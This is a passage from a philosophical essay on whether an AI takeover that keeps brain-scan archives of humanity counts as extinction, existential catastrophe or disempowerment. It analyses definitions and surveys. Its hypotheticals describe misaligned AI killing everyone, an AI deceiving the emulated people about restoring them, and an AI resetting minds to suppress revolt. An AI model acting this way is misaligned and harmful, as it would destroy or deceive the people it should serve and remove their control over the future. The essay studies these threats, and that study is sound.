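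Many people don't value the future this way. Someone might think that ten billion people with good lives and a healthy culture are most of what matters, and that filling more galaxies would add little. On that view, f could be close to 1 even if the restored people never left Earth, and the verdict would depend mainly on r.

Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that the usual terms rule this attitude out. Under these terms, a civilization could live happily on Earth until the sun died, or even find a way to survive that, and still have suffered an existential catastrophe without anyone alive noticing. Arepo favours adding up welfare across everyone who ever lives, but thinks the question shouldn't be settled by the choice of terms. They also want to separate how long civilization lasts from how good life in it is. That distinction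 is useful for the hosted population. Alice could spend a billion contented years in her garden, and the usual definitions would count all of them as part of an existential catastrophe.

### Who could open the archive

The scans can't run themselves, so r depends on what others will do. The AI might already intend to restore people, or might later decide to. Aliens might buy the scans. A later AI, either a rival or one the first AI builds, might acquire the archive and have different goals. Suppose the AI has an 8% chance of restoring humanity, aliens have a 5% chance if it doesn't, and a later AI has a 5% chance if neither of them does. Then r is about 17%. With f at 1, this is enough to avoid a catastrophe at the 90% setting, though none of the three chances would be enough alone.

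These chances would have different values of f. Aliens who want humans as curiosities might restore a few thousand and keep them in an enclosure. A later AI could also decide to erase the scans and reuse the drives.

The scans may contribute less to r than they seem to. An AI that can run a brain scan could presumably also design new conscious minds or build new people from stored genomes. If its goals include creating many good lives, it can do so without an archive, and having an archive would not give it that goal. So from an impartial point of view, humanity's prospects depend much more on the AI's goals than on what it has stored. The scans make a large difference only if somebody wants those particular people back, or wants humans and has no other way to create them.

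#### Whether a chance that somebody else controls is ours

It's not obvious that humanity has any potential if an AI decides what becomes of it. In a passage that a commenter quoted under Arepo's post, Ord explains that our potential depends on what all humans can achieve by acting together. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who can respond to moral reasons and decide to do what is best. If we fail, he writes, that "upward force" will vanish from the world. No human can act in a sealed archive, so by this standard humanity has no potential there, even if the AI plans a splendid restoration.

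A defender of the archive could reply that children's prospects also depend on other people. Ord compares permanently giving up technological progress to parents choosing not to educate their child. We still say the potential belongs to the child, because the child will do the rest once the parents have done their part. Similarly, the AI has to start the program, but after that Alice would act for herself.

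This reply is good if the AI restores people and then leaves them alone. It is much weaker if the AI supervises them forever, because they are like children who never grow up, and the AI still determines how well their future goes.

On Greaves's test, control matters only through r and f. Suppose it is certain that after a century the AI will restore everyone to excellent lives in which they decide nothing important, and that this future is worth 90% of what we expected before. The loss is then 10%, far short of a catastrophe. On Ord's explanation, humanity would have permanently lost its ability to make the world better, so it's hard to see how most of its potential could remain. Someone who thinks human control over the future is valuable in itself can reach a similar answer with Greaves's test by giving the supervised future a much lower f.

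### When the loss becomes permanent

Bostrom calls a future "irremediably" flawed if it "cannot feasibly be subsequently put right", but he doesn't specify who would have to be able to put it right. The people in a sealed archive can't get themselves out, but an AI with the right equipment could quickly release them. The archive is therefore remediable if the AI's abilities count, even if nobody ever opens it. If only human abilities count, no archive is remediable, including one that the AI intends to open.

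Arepo thinks the category "unrecoverable" is superfluous, because every state has some probability of leading to a good future and no natural line separates the recoverable states from the rest. On some assumptions, our present chances are already poor enough to count as unrecoverable. This criticism applies well to the archive, where the same drives in the same vault could have almost any chance of recovery, depending on their owner's plans.

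An owner can keep its plans secret, which makes it hard to say when the catastrophe happened. Suppose the owner is an AI that promises the people in its simulation new bodies in a thousand years but doesn't intend to provide them. They reasonably look forward to returning to the physical world. After six centuries, Alice discovers the AI's real plans.

Greaves discusses a similar case, *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and its citizens have good reason to hope that a resistance movement will succeed. Only the inner circle knows that the regime's AI technology has made it permanent. One way to apply the test is to ask how good we'd expect the future to be if we learned that the citizens had discovered this. We'd expect a much worse future than before, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the discovery only reveals a loss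 that has already happened. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what the discovery would cause, an operation called counterfactual imaging. The discovery doesn't make the regime permanent, so it causes no loss, and the takeover remains the catastrophe. By the same reasoning, the catastrophe in Alice's case had already happened six centuries earlier.

Greaves's definition depends on someone's evidence. When everyone is dead, that may have to be either ours, as we judge the scenario in advance, or the AI's. We don't know whether the AI will ever run the scans, but it may know, so the same archive could have an r of 20% for us and zero for the AI. Greaves considers avoiding this by using objective chances, like a coin's even chance of landing heads. If the AI's goals made it almost certain from the start that it would never run the scans, then on this approach the sealed archive was always nearly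 as bad as no archive, whatever anyone believed. She leans against the approach because it is unclear which level of description should determine the chances.

Another option is to judge the takeover by what actually happens afterward. If the AI never runs the scans, the takeover lost everything. If it restores everyone to a future as good as the one they lost, there was no existential catastrophe. This test is simple, but nobody could know the answer at the time of the takeover. If existential catastrophe is instead defined by expected value, the takeover can be one even if the AI later restores everyone. The restoration can then be an existential eucatastrophe, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's name for an event that increases the expected value of the future by a comparable amount.

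Measuring humanity's potential by its expected value also has a strange implication if the AI destroys the archive unopened. Suppose r is 20% until the AI wipes the drives in 2100. The expected value of humanity's future then falls from 0.2 to zero, so deleting the files is an existential catastrophe in its own right, even though on most theories of personal identity nobody dies that day, because the people in the files were already dead.

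The judgments in the table depend on what actually happens in each case, assuming that the AI creates nothing valuable apart from what it does with the archive.

| Case | If value grows with the number of good lives | If a modest but flourishing human world is worth nearly as much |
|---|---|---|
| No archive | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Sealed archive | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Sampled archive | Catastrophe, possibly worse than extinction | Catastrophe, possibly worse than extinction |
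| Hosted population | Catastrophe, unless the AI gives them a large share of its resources | Depends on whether a simulated world under AI control can flourish |
| Restored population | Catastrophe, unless they get back much of the universe | No catastrophe if they recover fully |

### AI as humanity's successor

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all use "humanity" to include more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and suggests that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that species boundaries match what we have reason to value. He thinks that permanently preventing humans from changing into something else might be an existential catastrophe.

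An AI that kills everyone also comes from Earth and can do science, so Bostrom's 2013 definition of human extinction, read literally, doesn't cover a takeover in which the AI survives, even if it keeps no archive. Such a takeover can still be an existential catastrophe under his category of flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value. His example is a future in which machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so there is great wealth and arguably nobody to enjoy it. His 2002 paper is similarly ambiguous, listing superintelligence with the wrong goals both as a way for intelligent life to go extinct and as a way for it to survive with a poor future.

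If the AI creates something valuable, we can add a term to the test, a, which is the value of everything the AI brings about apart from restoring people, as a fraction of what we expected before. The loss is then 1 − r × f − a. If a is 0.6, the loss is at most 40%, so the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe at either setting, even if the AI destroyed every scan. Greaves accepts that this could happen. She doesn't require the AI to be conscious, because an AI with no feelings might still create large numbers of other beings with very good lives.

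Some technologists have defended a similar conclusion with less care. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has asked what would be so bad about AIs killing us all and taking over, since humans also succeeded earlier forms of life. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to Sutton and Page. They agree that minds unlike ours can matter morally, whether or not they run on neurons, and they hope that humanity will one day build minds that surpass it. But they expect *a* to be close to zero. They think a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want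 a universe full of flourishing minds. Most possible minds don't care about variety or about other beings' happiness, and one that doesn't would probably use up resources that others might have needed, including aliens with young civilizations.

Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human shapes that perform complicated dances to satisfy drives left over from the AI's training. No two puppets ever say the same thing, but none of them feels anything, and nobody is watching.

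Most of this is a disagreement about facts. Greaves claims only that a takeover need not be a catastrophe if the successors' lives are good, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this while denying that those lives would be good. Evidence about what AIs are likely to want could therefore settle much of the disagreement, though not the question of which beings are conscious. The office workers that the AI breeds in *AI 2027* are a hard case, because they have bodies and might be quite happy. If they are, their lives would add to a on an impartial count, even if we find their existence repulsive. The archive is little evidence about a, since an AI could store scans for research or trade without caring how anyone feels.

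Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that wiping out humanity would be a tragedy in its own right. If so, a takeover could be among the worst crimes imaginable and still not be an existential catastrophe, because that term depends on the future as a whole. They add that nobody has to choose between keeping the universe for humans and letting the first superintelligence have it, since people could take their time and create successors deliberately.

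Some people would object to replacement even if the successors were happy. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects. It includes the pursuit of knowledge and of a fairer society, particular cultural traditions, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Adams thinks continuity matters to this project as it does to a single life, so a good future unconnected to ours wouldn't make up for its loss. On this view, the archive matters more than it does on an impartial count, because restored people could resume their unfinished work, while happy strangers would have to start their own. A hosted population could also continue much of the project, but the hope for grandchildren would depend on the AI allowing emulations to have descendants.

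### Where personal identity matters

On an impartial count, it makes no difference whether Alice survives the scan. Suppose the AI restores eight billion people who remember our lives. If they are happy, their future is equally valuable whether they are the people who died or new people with the same memories. Settling whether people survive uploading would therefore not change r, f or a. It matters much more whether the emulations are conscious, because a simulated world in which nobody feels anything would be worth about as much as the puppet shows.

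Personal identity becomes relevant if we give special weight to people who are alive now. In 2002, Bostrom suggested that much of what makes a posthuman future desirable might be that it includes as many as possible of the people alive today. If that's right, even a smooth transition to a wonderful future eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now living would miss it. He made an exception for people whom cryonics had successfully preserved. The same exception would cover people in an archive if a scan can preserve a person. Bostrom didn't endorse this way of valuing the future and left the problem open.

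Suppose 30% of the value of a fully restored future comes from its containing the people who died in the takeover, and the rest comes from its containing good lives of any kind. Suppose also that r, the chance of restoration, is 60%. If the psychological theory is true, scanned people survive, so f, the share of full value that a restored future would have, is 1 and the loss is 40%. If the organism theory is true, they don't survive, so f is 0.7 and the loss is 58%. With the threshold in Greaves's test set at 50%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the organism theory but not on the psychological theory. If r is 20%, the losses are 80% and 86%, so it is an existential catastrophe on both. Even with this much weight on existing people, the theory of personal identity changes the verdict only when restoration is fairly likely.

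Some people think an outcome can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for particular people, and many of them count only people who already exist. On that view, if the restored people are new, f is zero and restoration cannot help, however likely it is. If they are the same people, f could be very high, because they might live far longer than they otherwise would have. Bostrom points out that even on a view like this, how long a software mind lives depends on the physical resources it controls. Alice's share of the AI's computers would then matter more to her than whether she ever got her body back.

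## Disempowerment: whether people in an archive have lost power or ceased to exist

If the woman in the simulated garden is Alice, she still exists but is disempowered, because she has no control over her future. She can't leave, and the AI can switch off the garden at any time. Writers on AI have arrived at the idea of disempowerment in two ways.

In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a six-step argument. The fifth step is that misaligned AI systems gain so much power that they permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He thought the sixth step about 95% likely given the others, but he kept it separate because losing control is different from losing most of the future's value, even if the two usually happen together.

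In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described how people could lose control without any AI takeover. They argue that as AI does more of the work in the economy, government and culture, those systems need people less and respond to them less. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning about societal systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control". GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025) adds that the loss could become permanent even if people can still shut the AIs down. For example, a government might be able to shut down the AIs that run its economy but not dare to, because a rival country would keep its own running.

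### Someone has to lack the power

Some writers use "disempowerment" more broadly, to include extinction. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower us by 2100 and gives extinction as an example. In one sense this is right, since killing a king does take away his power. But disempowerment as a lasting condition requires someone who still exists and lacks power, and the dead king no longer exists.

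For humanity to have lost power, the people who lost it must also be human. If emulations are people but not human, the hosted population consists of captive successors, and humanity is extinct.

It matters less whether the hosted people are the same people who lived before the takeover, because humanity could be disempowered even if the AI had created each of its present members. If the organism theory is true, everyone in the hosted population is new and never had any power to lose. But children born into slavery never had any freedom to lose, and we still say that their people were enslaved.

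The hosted population therefore fits the definition, provided that emulations count as human. Its members might still live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, predicts that AIs will probably let humanity survive in great comfort on a tiny share of the universe's matter and energy. People would never have the resources to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. The post counts any minds that originate from modern civilization as humanity's future, even if none of them is biological, so Alice in her garden would be included.

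One of the post's reasons for optimism is that the AIs would have no use for us. People treat farm animals badly because they want something from them, whereas a superintelligence with mature technology would have easier ways to get anything humans could provide. This reason doesn't apply to the sampled archive, where the AI runs people because it has a use for them.

A sealed archive contains disempowered people only if stored scans are people. The comparison with frozen embryos and anaesthetized patients gave little reason to think they are.

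A restored population could be disempowered after humanity had gone extinct. A comment under the same post describes an AI that doesn't upload anyone because it would take too many resources. It keeps genetic data and, when convenient, makes new humans, has AIs pretend to be the society that raises them, and restores the culture from copies of the internet. The commenter writes that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity". If the AI stayed in charge, the new people would be disempowered, and everyone alive today would be dead. The same is true of a restored population that has the memories of the dead, if a scan can't preserve a person.

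#### People who exist when the AI chooses

The sampled archive is harder to classify. When the AI wakes Alice for an hour, she is a powerless human for that hour, if emulations are human, because she doesn't decide what happens in that time or whether the AI will wake her again.

Charles I of England had similar control over Parliament, which could meet only when he summoned it. He dissolved it in 1629 and ruled without it for eleven years. He called it back in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots, and its members used this need to demand changes. Alice might try the same thing if the AI woke her to learn something from her. But if she refused to talk, the AI could delete her and restart her from the original scan, with no memory of refusing, until it found an approach that worked. Charles's opponents could also go on living, writing to each other and planning between parliaments,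 but Alice can't do any of this between wakings.

If the AI saves a person's state after each run, she has one life with long gaps, and it's natural to say she is disempowered throughout that life. If it always reloads the original scan, running the archive is better described as creating a series of short captivities, with no humans in between. How often and how long the AI runs the scans also matters. If it pauses a simulated world for a second each day, the people there are still a hosted population, but if it runs that world for only an hour each century, they are extinct nearly all the time. There is no obvious cutoff between these cases.

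### Prisoners, wards and coma patients

Prisoners show that people can lose nearly all control over their lives and remain a people. On Robben Island, where South Africa held opponents of apartheid, prisoners taught one another and went on hunger strike for better conditions, and one of them, Nelson Mandela, became the country's president in 1994. The hosted population could have teachers and politicians too. But Mandela's jailers had to worry about his allies outside the prison, and they couldn't read his thoughts. An AI that runs a simulated world stores every mind in it. If the inhabitants planned a revolt, the AI could restore the previous day's copy and remove whatever had prompted the plan.

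Guardianship is a better model of a kind AI. In some countries a court can give one adult authority over where another lives, how her money is spent and what medical treatment she gets. Her guardian may choose more wisely than she would, but she has still lost control. Britney Spears recorded albums and performed for years while a court-ordered conservatorship controlled her affairs, and a judge ended it in 2021 after she asked the court to. The comparison fails at that point, because a guardian answers to a court, while Alice could appeal only to the AI that controls her.

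A patient in a long coma seems closest to someone in a sealed archive. She can't do anything, but she can still lose power. If her brother empties her bank account, he takes the money from her, and she'll be poorer if she wakes. So people in a sealed archive could also have lost power, even though none of them is awake. But the coma patient has a living brain, which might recover without anyone restarting it. If she had died, her brother would have been robbing her heirs. The comparison therefore only helps someone who already believes that Alice still exists.

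### Whether power could come back

Whether people could win back power doesn't determine whether they have lost it or ceased to exist. Captives can sometimes free themselves and an archive can't, but captives of a superintelligence might have no chance either. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with what the humans need to live. People guarded that way could never free themselves, but they would plainly be disempowered rather than extinct.

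The hosted population and the sealed archive therefore both have to rely on somebody else. To give power back to the hosted population, the AI would only have to hand over the controls, but with a sealed archive it would first have to make people who could take them.

A sealed archive is a different condition from disempowerment, unless scans are people. One could call it the limiting case of disempowerment, because the AI could give people less and less, from a village to a simulation, then to an hour each century, and finally to nothing. But a choir whose members leave one by one no longer exists after the last departure, and the same reasoning applies to the people in the archive. If scans are people, the archive would be the most complete disempowerment possible.

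| Case | Is there a human who lacks power? | How could control return to humans? |
|---|---|---|
| No archive | No | It couldn't |
| Sealed archive | No, unless a stored scan is a person | Whoever holds the archive would have to run the scans and then give up control |
| Sampled archive | During runs, if emulations are human | The AI would have to keep someone running and give up control |
| Hosted population | Yes, if emulations are human | The AI would have to give up control, or make a mistake |
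| Restored population | Yes, unless the AI gives up control when it restores them | As for the hosted population, though people outside a simulation are harder to reset |

### Surveys that count both together

Forecasters often avoid these distinctions by asking about extinction and disempowerment in one question. The best-known example is the survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts, which has run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the project's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 edition asked researchers to estimate the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of three versions. The general one asked about future AI advances, another added "within the next 100 years", and the last asked about humans' inability to control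 advanced AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general version in 2023 was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The survey researchers asked the same kind of question again in December 2024 but published the answers only in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the mean is probably the better guide to how much changed. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied.

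The combined wording lets a researcher who expects the AI to scan everyone and run them for ever include that outcome without deciding whether it is extinction. If it isn't extinction, it is permanent disempowerment. The wording also covers the sealed archive, whether the people stored in it have ceased to exist or only lost power. Only the restored population is hard to classify, because a gap followed by full recovery isn't permanent.

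The disadvantage is that nobody can separate extinction from disempowerment in the answers afterwards. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of everyone's death and one who sees a 10% chance of comfortable captivity would submit the same number. The word "similarly" makes this worse, because each respondent has to judge whether a disempowerment is as severe as extinction. Someone who cares mainly about settling other galaxies might count a pleasant world run by AIs, but someone who cares mainly about her children probably wouldn't.

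The wording has spread to a survey covered in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about "mänsklighetens undergång", the downfall of humanity, which it defined as extinction caused by advanced AI before 2050, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Readers who saw only the headline phrase would probably not realize that it included futures in which everyone is alive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already objected to the framing of the AI Impacts question.

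### Is permanent disempowerment as bad as extinction?

People who group disempowerment with extinction usually have the long-term future in mind. In his discussion with Christiano, Soares granted that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of its own. He hadn't tried to work out which was most likely, because he thought the answer mattered little compared with losing everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the reachable universe at about four billion galaxies, so even one star would be a tiny fraction of what humanity could have had.

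Others combine disempowerment with extinction because they expect disempowered people to die out. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* predicts that AIs would come to control an ever larger share of real resources and that humans would probably not survive this for long. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called lasting disempowerment a very fragile balance, since we'd go extinct if the AIs valued us slightly less and they'd share some power if they valued us slightly more. The post itself predicts that AIs able to keep their values from drifting would retain even a weak concern for humans indefinitely. If it's right, we can't combine the two outcomes on the ground that one leads to the other. An archive also makes the balance less fragile, because an AI whose interest in humans had faded might still keep them as software after it stopped maintaining their bodies.

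A commenter took the other side, telling Soares that most people care more about their families' survival than about distant galaxies. The commenter compared warnings of near-certain death to a climate activist claiming that one missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares replied that many people say their concerns are that narrow when asked, but he guessed that on reflection they would realize they were mistaken. Neither offered evidence about what people would conclude.

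*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides a little evidence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Readers chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom from a scale that ran from mass suffering, through extinction, to a much richer but more unequal world. In one outcome, which resembled an archive, the AI freezes everyone while its expansion overheats the Earth, then thaws them when the planet has recovered. The poll's writer expected nearly everyone to call this doom, while a commenter asked whether any serious literature had examined it.

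About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, and some of the disempowerment outcomes included rapidly rising human welfare, which makes them easier to accept. Still, concern for the long-term future is common on that forum, so one might have expected more members to count losing the universe as doom.

A person's estimate of "doom" can depend heavily on whether the word includes disempowerment. One respondent put 15% on a catastrophe with mass deaths and 60% on humans losing power without one. This person's chance of doom is 15% if the word means only mass death, and about 75% if it also includes disempowerment.

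Some combined figures cover outcomes that are more alike. Levin's 29% figure covers both extinction and the survival of a tiny fraction of humanity in "zoo-like conditions". Nearly everybody dies either way, so the figure is almost as useful to a worried parent as a separate estimate of extinction. The AI Impacts wording, by contrast, can include a takeover in which nobody dies.

Someone can also think the outcomes equally bad and still treat them as distinct. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* follows Ord in treating extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but loses its potential, as separate kinds of existential catastrophe. Its definition of extinction excludes replacement by descendants we'd be happy to have replace us, such as emulations. Hardly anyone would be happy with emulations that an AI made after killing everyone, so the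 exception probably doesn't cover the hosted population. Whether the outcome is extinction or failed continuation then depends on whether emulations are still humanity.

Someone who cares only about the long-term future can often leave open whether people survive being scanned, because humanity has lost most of the universe either way. A parent who wants to know whether her children will die can't. If people survive scanning, an AI that hosts all eight billion of them has taken over and put her children somewhere they can't leave. If they don't, her children are dead, and the AI is running different people who remember her.

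## What is lost when only an archive remains

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, even if humanity never goes extinct. The main difference seems to be that without extinction, other people will outlive them. If people survive being scanned, an AI that hosts all eight billion of them but creates no new people would save everyone alive and still end the chain of generations.

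Whether it is a disaster for only an archive to remain depends on why extinction is bad. Philosophers have proposed several reasons, and only some of them still apply if an archive survives.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates going extinct, the process in which people die, from being extinct, the condition afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or kills them against their will. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if going extinct is bad, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children and the species died out without anyone suffering. On further-loss views, a world without humans is bad in itself, however it came about. Torres mostly holds an equivalence view but stresses that a violent extinction would be worse than anyone can imagine.

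For an equivalence theorist, the archive matters only through what happens to individuals. A pleasant garden afterwards doesn't make a massacre like the one in *AI 2027* any less terrible. If Alice survives the scan, she has still suffered fear and pain and lost her freedom in the takeover. If she doesn't, she has also lost her life, and a pleasant life for the emulation does nothing to make up for that.

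Torres adds that people who know everyone is dying may suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, since they can't tell each other that life will go on. Knowing about the archive might console some of them. Others would be more frightened of it than of dying, depending on what they thought the AI would use the scans for.

### People who would have lived

The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Derek Parfit* describes how, at the end of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and the history of civilization might have only just begun.

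The 99% war kills about eight billion people but lets later generations be born. A hosted population without children has almost the opposite effect, since nobody dies if people survive scanning, but no new generations follow. If the main loss in extinction is all the people who will never live, the archive is far worse than the war, though nearly anyone alive today would prefer the risks of a pleasant simulation to those of the war.

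Emulations might live for a very long time, however. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people were still to come if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady population, with lives of a hundred years. Those people would live 50 quadrillion years in total. Eight billion emulations running for the same ten million years would live 80 quadrillion, but there would be only about one sixty-thousandth as many of them. Someone who judges outcomes by total happiness would have no reason to mind, but someone who thinks it matters that new people keep arriving would lose nearly everything they value. Parfit's comparison doesn't distinguish these two concerns, because until now getting more years of human life has always required more humans.

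A sealed archive keeps neither the years nor the people. A restored population can recover both if the AI lets it have children.

Some philosophers think that failing to create happy people wrongs nobody, so the loss of future generations can't be what makes causing extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that merely possible people have no claim on us. The sealed archive makes it hard to say who is merely possible. If an emulation of Alice would be Alice, then someone who once existed is missing out on more life, and she has as good a complaint as a patient whom nobody bothers to wake. If the emulation would be a new person, the AI that leaves Alice's scan unused has only failed to create someone, like a couple who don't have another child.

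### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

Suppose the AI runs a trillion copies of the scans at once, gives each a happy century, and deletes them all. If extinction is bad because it reduces the number of happy lives, this is better than thousands of years of ordinary history. Johann Frick raises a similar puzzle about ordinary people in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). Rather than appeal to the number of happy lives, he prefers the answer that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. James Fanciullo summarizes the idea by comparing humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Anyone who properly appreciates such things wants them to last, which isn't the same as wanting as many of them as possible.

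Frick values humanity for its reasoning and language, its response to moral reasons, its ability to make and enjoy art, and its sense of history. Although a defender of the sealed archive might hope that humanity survives in it as a painting survives in a locked vault, nobody in the archive exercises these capacities.

The hosted population is harder to judge. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, points out that we can protect the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow as old ones fall. Her point is about beings who die. Emulations need not die, so an AI could preserve humanity much as Egypt preserves the Sphinx, by maintaining what already exists. Frick imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species continues, but traditions and the ties between parents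 and children disappear. A childless hosted population keeps its traditions and existing families, but the species is gone and after a few decades nobody is young. If Frick's world has lost a lot of what we mean by "humanity", the hosted population has probably lost something too, though less.

Finneron-Burns takes a stricter view. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, all of which must be present. On her view, humanity would end if a catastrophe left only one man and one woman who could feed themselves but never rebuild, or if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason. It would also end if uploads replaced us, even if they could do everything we can do.

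She recognizes that she has to explain why bodies matter, and borrows an answer from Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the cosmos, it may make no difference whether humans or machines write the music, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This works well as an objection to replacement by an unfamiliar AI but badly as an objection to an archive of people we know, since anyone whose sister had been scanned would probably feel more kinship with her emulation than with a stranger with a body.

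### Projects that need successors

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asked how people would react if they knew they would live a normal lifespan but everyone else on Earth would die thirty days after them. By "afterlife" he meant the ordinary lives of people who outlive us. He conjectured that many of us would stop caring about much of what we do. He also cited P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which babies are no longer born and people lose interest even in food, sex and music. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout (2019), Scheffler also held that taking part in a tradition lets people see themselves as custodians of its values for those who come later.

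Suppose that thirty days after your death an AI will kill everyone and keep their scans. Whether a project is still worth working on tomorrow then depends on the project and on what the AI plans to do with the scans. If the archive stays sealed and the scans are never run, curing cancer and writing novels are both pointless except for the pleasure they give people alive now. A hosted population, living in a simulation, could read the novel but would have no use for the cure unless the AI simulated tumours. A restored population, with biological bodies again, could read the novel and, if the AI kept the laboratory notes, use the cure.

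Scheffler's argument may raise a separate problem for the people in a hosted population. According to the publisher's summary of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book based on his lectures, he concludes that we can lead lives full of value only if we die and others live. Childless emulations who run forever would meet neither condition. It isn't obvious that they would despair, though, because Alice could spend four thousand years finishing her own cathedral, whereas James's characters know that nobody will finish what they start.

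*Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) points out that Scheffler concentrates on how people would react to having no successors, and asks instead how they ought to react. An emulation's actual reaction could differ completely from the one it ought to have. An AI could keep Alice cheerful by falsely telling her that other humans live outside the garden and are waiting for her poems. She would react exactly as we do, although her reason for writing for them would be an illusion.

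### Debts to the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard's *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) argues that even if everyone alive agreed to end humanity, the dead would have grounds for complaint. People gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity, and ending humanity makes those sacrifices less worthwhile. In the paper's example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and will die ten years earlier because of it. Jeff drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis within four months. Most people think Jeff has wronged Michael.

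Although nobody chooses extinction in an AI takeover, the dead would have a complaint against people who knowingly took a large risk of losing everything. It would be similar to the complaint against Jeff, who didn't choose cirrhosis but did choose to drink.

*Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), a reply by Finneron-Burns, argues that it's unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. She also doubts that we can betray the trust of people with whom we never had an agreement. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will pay for their children's college, and they buy a kitchen instead, she thinks they haven't betrayed you. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future*, answer that the neighbours do betray you but may have a good enough excuse. They also argue that worthwhileness comes in degrees, so a sacrifice can always become more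 or less worthwhile.

This last point helps in assessing the hosted population, which keeps some of what earlier people made sacrifices for and wastes the rest. Its members still have languages, songs and political ideas, but they have no use for drained marshes or the smallpox vaccine. The move would leave some debts to earlier people unchanged. Kaczmarek and Beard mention our gratitude to people such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to treat a false alarm as an American nuclear attack. Many of us owe him our existence, and Alice could still be grateful to him in her garden.

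They also accept that nobody can oblige another person to sacrifice more than she has herself. So if the garden became unbearable, its inhabitants would have no duty to keep running for the sake of their ancestors.

The table assumes that emulations are conscious and that the AI treats people decently.

| Why extinction is bad | Sealed archive | Hosted population | Restored population |
|---|---|---|---|
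| People now alive die | Everyone dies | Depends on whether people survive as emulations | Depends on whether people survive in new bodies |
| Future people never live | None of them live | None live unless the AI permits descendants | They can live |
| Humanity's final value ends | Only a record remains | Culture continues, without bodies and perhaps without childhood | Returns after a gap |
| Projects lose their successors | All stop | Some continue, with the same people forever | Most can resume |
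| Past sacrifices go to waste | From the takeover onwards | Partly | Mostly not, unless much was destroyed |

No single definition of extinction matches every row of the table. The definition based on persons tracks whether people have died, and the one based on humanity's potential tracks whether there will be future people. Few of these reasons for caring about extinction concern *Homo sapiens* as a biological category, but the Red List definition has been a good guide to whether new generations will arrive, because every child so far has been an organism. When only a childless hosted population remains, the species is gone and every person may still be alive, but the Red List definition gives a better warning about the future than the definition based on persons.

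### People who see no loss

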